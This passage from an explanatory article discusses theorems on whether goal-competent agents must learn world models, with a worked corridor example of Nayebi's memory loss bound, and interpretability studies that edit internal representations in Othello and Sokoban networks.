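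Cifuentes uses this to extend the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. The theorem then holds even in an environment where every state looks the same, which he admits is counterintuitive. The agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. He suggests the result might no longer hold if the agent also had to be quick.

An agent that met the full assumption by being competent at every goal up to a certain length would usually have to observe its environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to go to the kitchen and switch on the dishwasher in the very next step. If the robot sometimes slips on the way, it needs its sensors to detect when it has arrived. But it needs them because of the dishwasher goal, and the proof works without any goals of that kind.

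Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided they achieve more than half of the best possible success probability. Below that level, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal and reveal nothing. He shows that a deterministic agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, a far smaller set, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

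### When an agent has to remember what it saw

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to proving that observations matter. Nayebi's agent sees a history of observations and actions and bets on whether a given sequence of further actions will lead to a given result. He asks what the agent must hold in memory if it bets well on average, a weaker requirement than doing well at every goal.

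Take a version of the corridor in which the lamp shows a colour, then goes dark, and is right 90% of the time. The agent has to bet on whether "right, right" will reach the goal. After one colour the probability is 0.9, and after the other it is 0.1. If the agent's memory doesn't keep the colour, it places the same bet in both cases and is right half the time, while the best possible rate is 90%. Its relative loss is

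$$1 - \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.44$$

In general, let $\gamma$ be how far the two probabilities lie on either side of one half, here 0.4. Let $q$ be the probability that the evaluation draws such a pair of histories, together with a bet that separates them, and that the agent's memory treats the two alike. Nayebi proves that the average relative loss is at least

$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

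With $q = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, this gives the same 0.44. An agent with a lower loss must treat some such histories differently. The two histories in the corridor differ only in the lamp's colour, so a low loss there shows that the agent responds usefully to the lamp.

As with pairs of episodes that need different actions, the evaluation has to include histories that call for different bets, so Nayebi excludes evaluations in which one answer is nearly always right. He also acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must keep track of differences the goals never test. His agent only places bets while the environment carries out a prescribed sequence of actions, so the result is about prediction more than control.

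Even a perfect agent's bets show only whether each probability is above or below one half. To estimate the actual values, Nayebi compares each bet with lotteries of known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

### Finding and changing what a network represents

These theorems rely only on the agent's behaviour, not on its internal workings. Researchers can also look for a model of the environment inside a trained network, then change it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a language model that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and had learned an internal representation of the board. When the study's researchers edited that representation, the language model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

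Researchers usually find such representations by training a second, smaller model to read them out of the network. Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear which of the two holds the knowledge. Editing the representation is a good answer, because a change in the network's behaviour shows that the network uses what was edited. Richens and colleagues worry that relying on such changes risks circular reasoning, because it amounts to assuming a causal world model from the start. That objection would be fair if researchers assumed the behaviour would change, but in the Othello study they observed the change.

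Richens and colleagues also cite research by Bush and colleagues (2025) as evidence that agents can learn to plan without a built-in model. Bush and colleagues found and altered internal plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Success on many different levels is good evidence against a single memorised sequence, but a network might achieve it by reacting to each position without planning ahead. Altering the plan distinguishes planning from reacting better than adding more levels would, because if the network then follows the altered plan, the plan was guiding its moves.
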